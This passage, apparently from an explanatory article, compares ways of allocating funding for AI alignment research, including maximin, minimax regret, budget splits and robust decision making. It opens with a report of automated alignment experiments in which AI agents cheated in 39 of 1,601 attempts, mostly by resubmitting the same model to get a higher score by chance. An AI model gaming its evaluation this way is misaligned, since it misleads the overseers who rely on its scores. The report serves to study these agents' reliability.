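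In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, close to the released model's 72 percent. But it had already had some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of audit that the agent was trying to improve on, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. Agents also outperformed people in an earlier Anthropic experiment, where the task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

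Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, and they warn that more determined cheating could be harder to catch. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each experiment would take much longer. Alignment research might then speed up less than research on making AI more capable.

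Automated research of this kind would probably help most where alignment is fairly easy and failures are easy to measure. Suppose that in the A/B example, AI researchers working alone would solve alignment in 90 percent of easy futures and 10 percent of hard ones, and that their success is independent of the funder's programme. Programme A would add 0.037 to the chance of a good outcome, and B 0.085. B's benefit would be about 2.3 times A's, up from about 1.2 times, because most of A's successes would come in easy futures, where the AI researchers would usually have solved alignment anyway.

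### Choosing without trusted probabilities

All of these weights need probabilities, and a funder may not trust anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is. The maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case, needs no probabilities. Programme B's worst result is 0.31 and A's is 0.17, so a funder using maximin would choose B. But the rule depends only on the worst case, so the funder would still choose B if B's result in the easy scenario fell from 0.85 to 0.40, however likely that scenario was.

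Another rule, minimax regret, takes both scenarios into account by picking the option whose largest regret, or opportunity loss, is smallest. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) explains that a choice whose largest regret is small is close to the best one in every scenario. A's largest regret is 0.14, which occurs if alignment is hard, and B's is 0.05, which occurs if it is easy, so this rule also favours B.

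A funder who can divide the budget can do better still. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the smallest achievable maximum regret when a mixture of two options is possible:

Smallest maximum regret = (A's regret × B's regret) / (A's regret + B's regret)

Each programme's regret is at its largest here, so the lowest maximum regret the funder can achieve is (0.14 × 0.05) / 0.19 = 0.037. If benefits are proportional to spending, the funder achieves this by giving 26 percent of the budget to A and 74 percent to B.

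| Choice | Outcome if easy | Outcome if hard | Largest regret | Average at 60% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.608 |
| All to B | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.634 |
| 26% to A, 74% to B | 0.863 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.627 |

The split has the same regret, 0.037, in both scenarios, so its expected loss is the same whatever their probabilities. A funder who believes the original 60 percent gives up 0.007 in expected value for this protection. Someone with good reason to be confident gives up more. If the easy scenario had a 99 percent probability, giving everything to A would lose only 0.0014 on average, while the split would still lose 0.037. Regret also depends on which options are compared. Adding a programme that scored 0.95 in the easy scenario would double B's largest regret, even though B itself had not changed.

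The split depends on knowing how the two programmes perform in the same scenario. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes economist Charles Manski's formula for a planner who knows only the range of results for each option. If the funder knew only that A's result lies between 0.17 and 0.90 and B's between 0.31 and 0.85, the formula would give 54 percent to B and 46 percent to A. A gets the extra 20 percentage points because the formula allows for cases that the two scenarios rule out, such as A doing well while B does badly.

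Some decision-makers cannot divide their effort between options. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms may require a health planner to give everyone the same treatment. A research funder is freer to divide its budget, but a quarter of it may be too little for a programme that needs a large team or its own computers.

Diminishing returns are a reason to split the budget even when the funder trusts the probabilities. Suppose each programme's chance of success grows with the square root of its share of the budget, and the two succeed or fail independently. Giving 30 percent to A and 70 percent to B produces an average outcome of 0.650, compared with 0.634 for B alone. The split slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome in the hard scenario, from 0.310 to 0.304. If returns were proportional and the funder trusted the 60 percent, splitting the budget would lower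 the average.

Robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, starts with a proposed plan instead of a set of probabilities. Analysts test the plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it misses the decision-maker's goals, and revise it to do better there. Suppose the funder wants to be within 0.05 of the best available result in every future. B barely meets that target with the original numbers, but misses it if its chance of solving easy alignment is below 0.6.

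If that chance were only 0.4, B would fall 0.10 short of A in the easy scenario. The funder would have to give A at least half the budget to meet the target there, but no more than 36 percent to meet it in the hard scenario, so no fixed split would work. The funder could accept a looser target, or start with B and move money to A if early results were poor, provided those results came before most of the budget was spent. Robust decision making can reveal conflicts like this, but it doesn't produce a single score that would settle them. The answer depends on the target and on which futures the analysts include, and leaving out a future because it seems far-fetched is also a judgement about probability.
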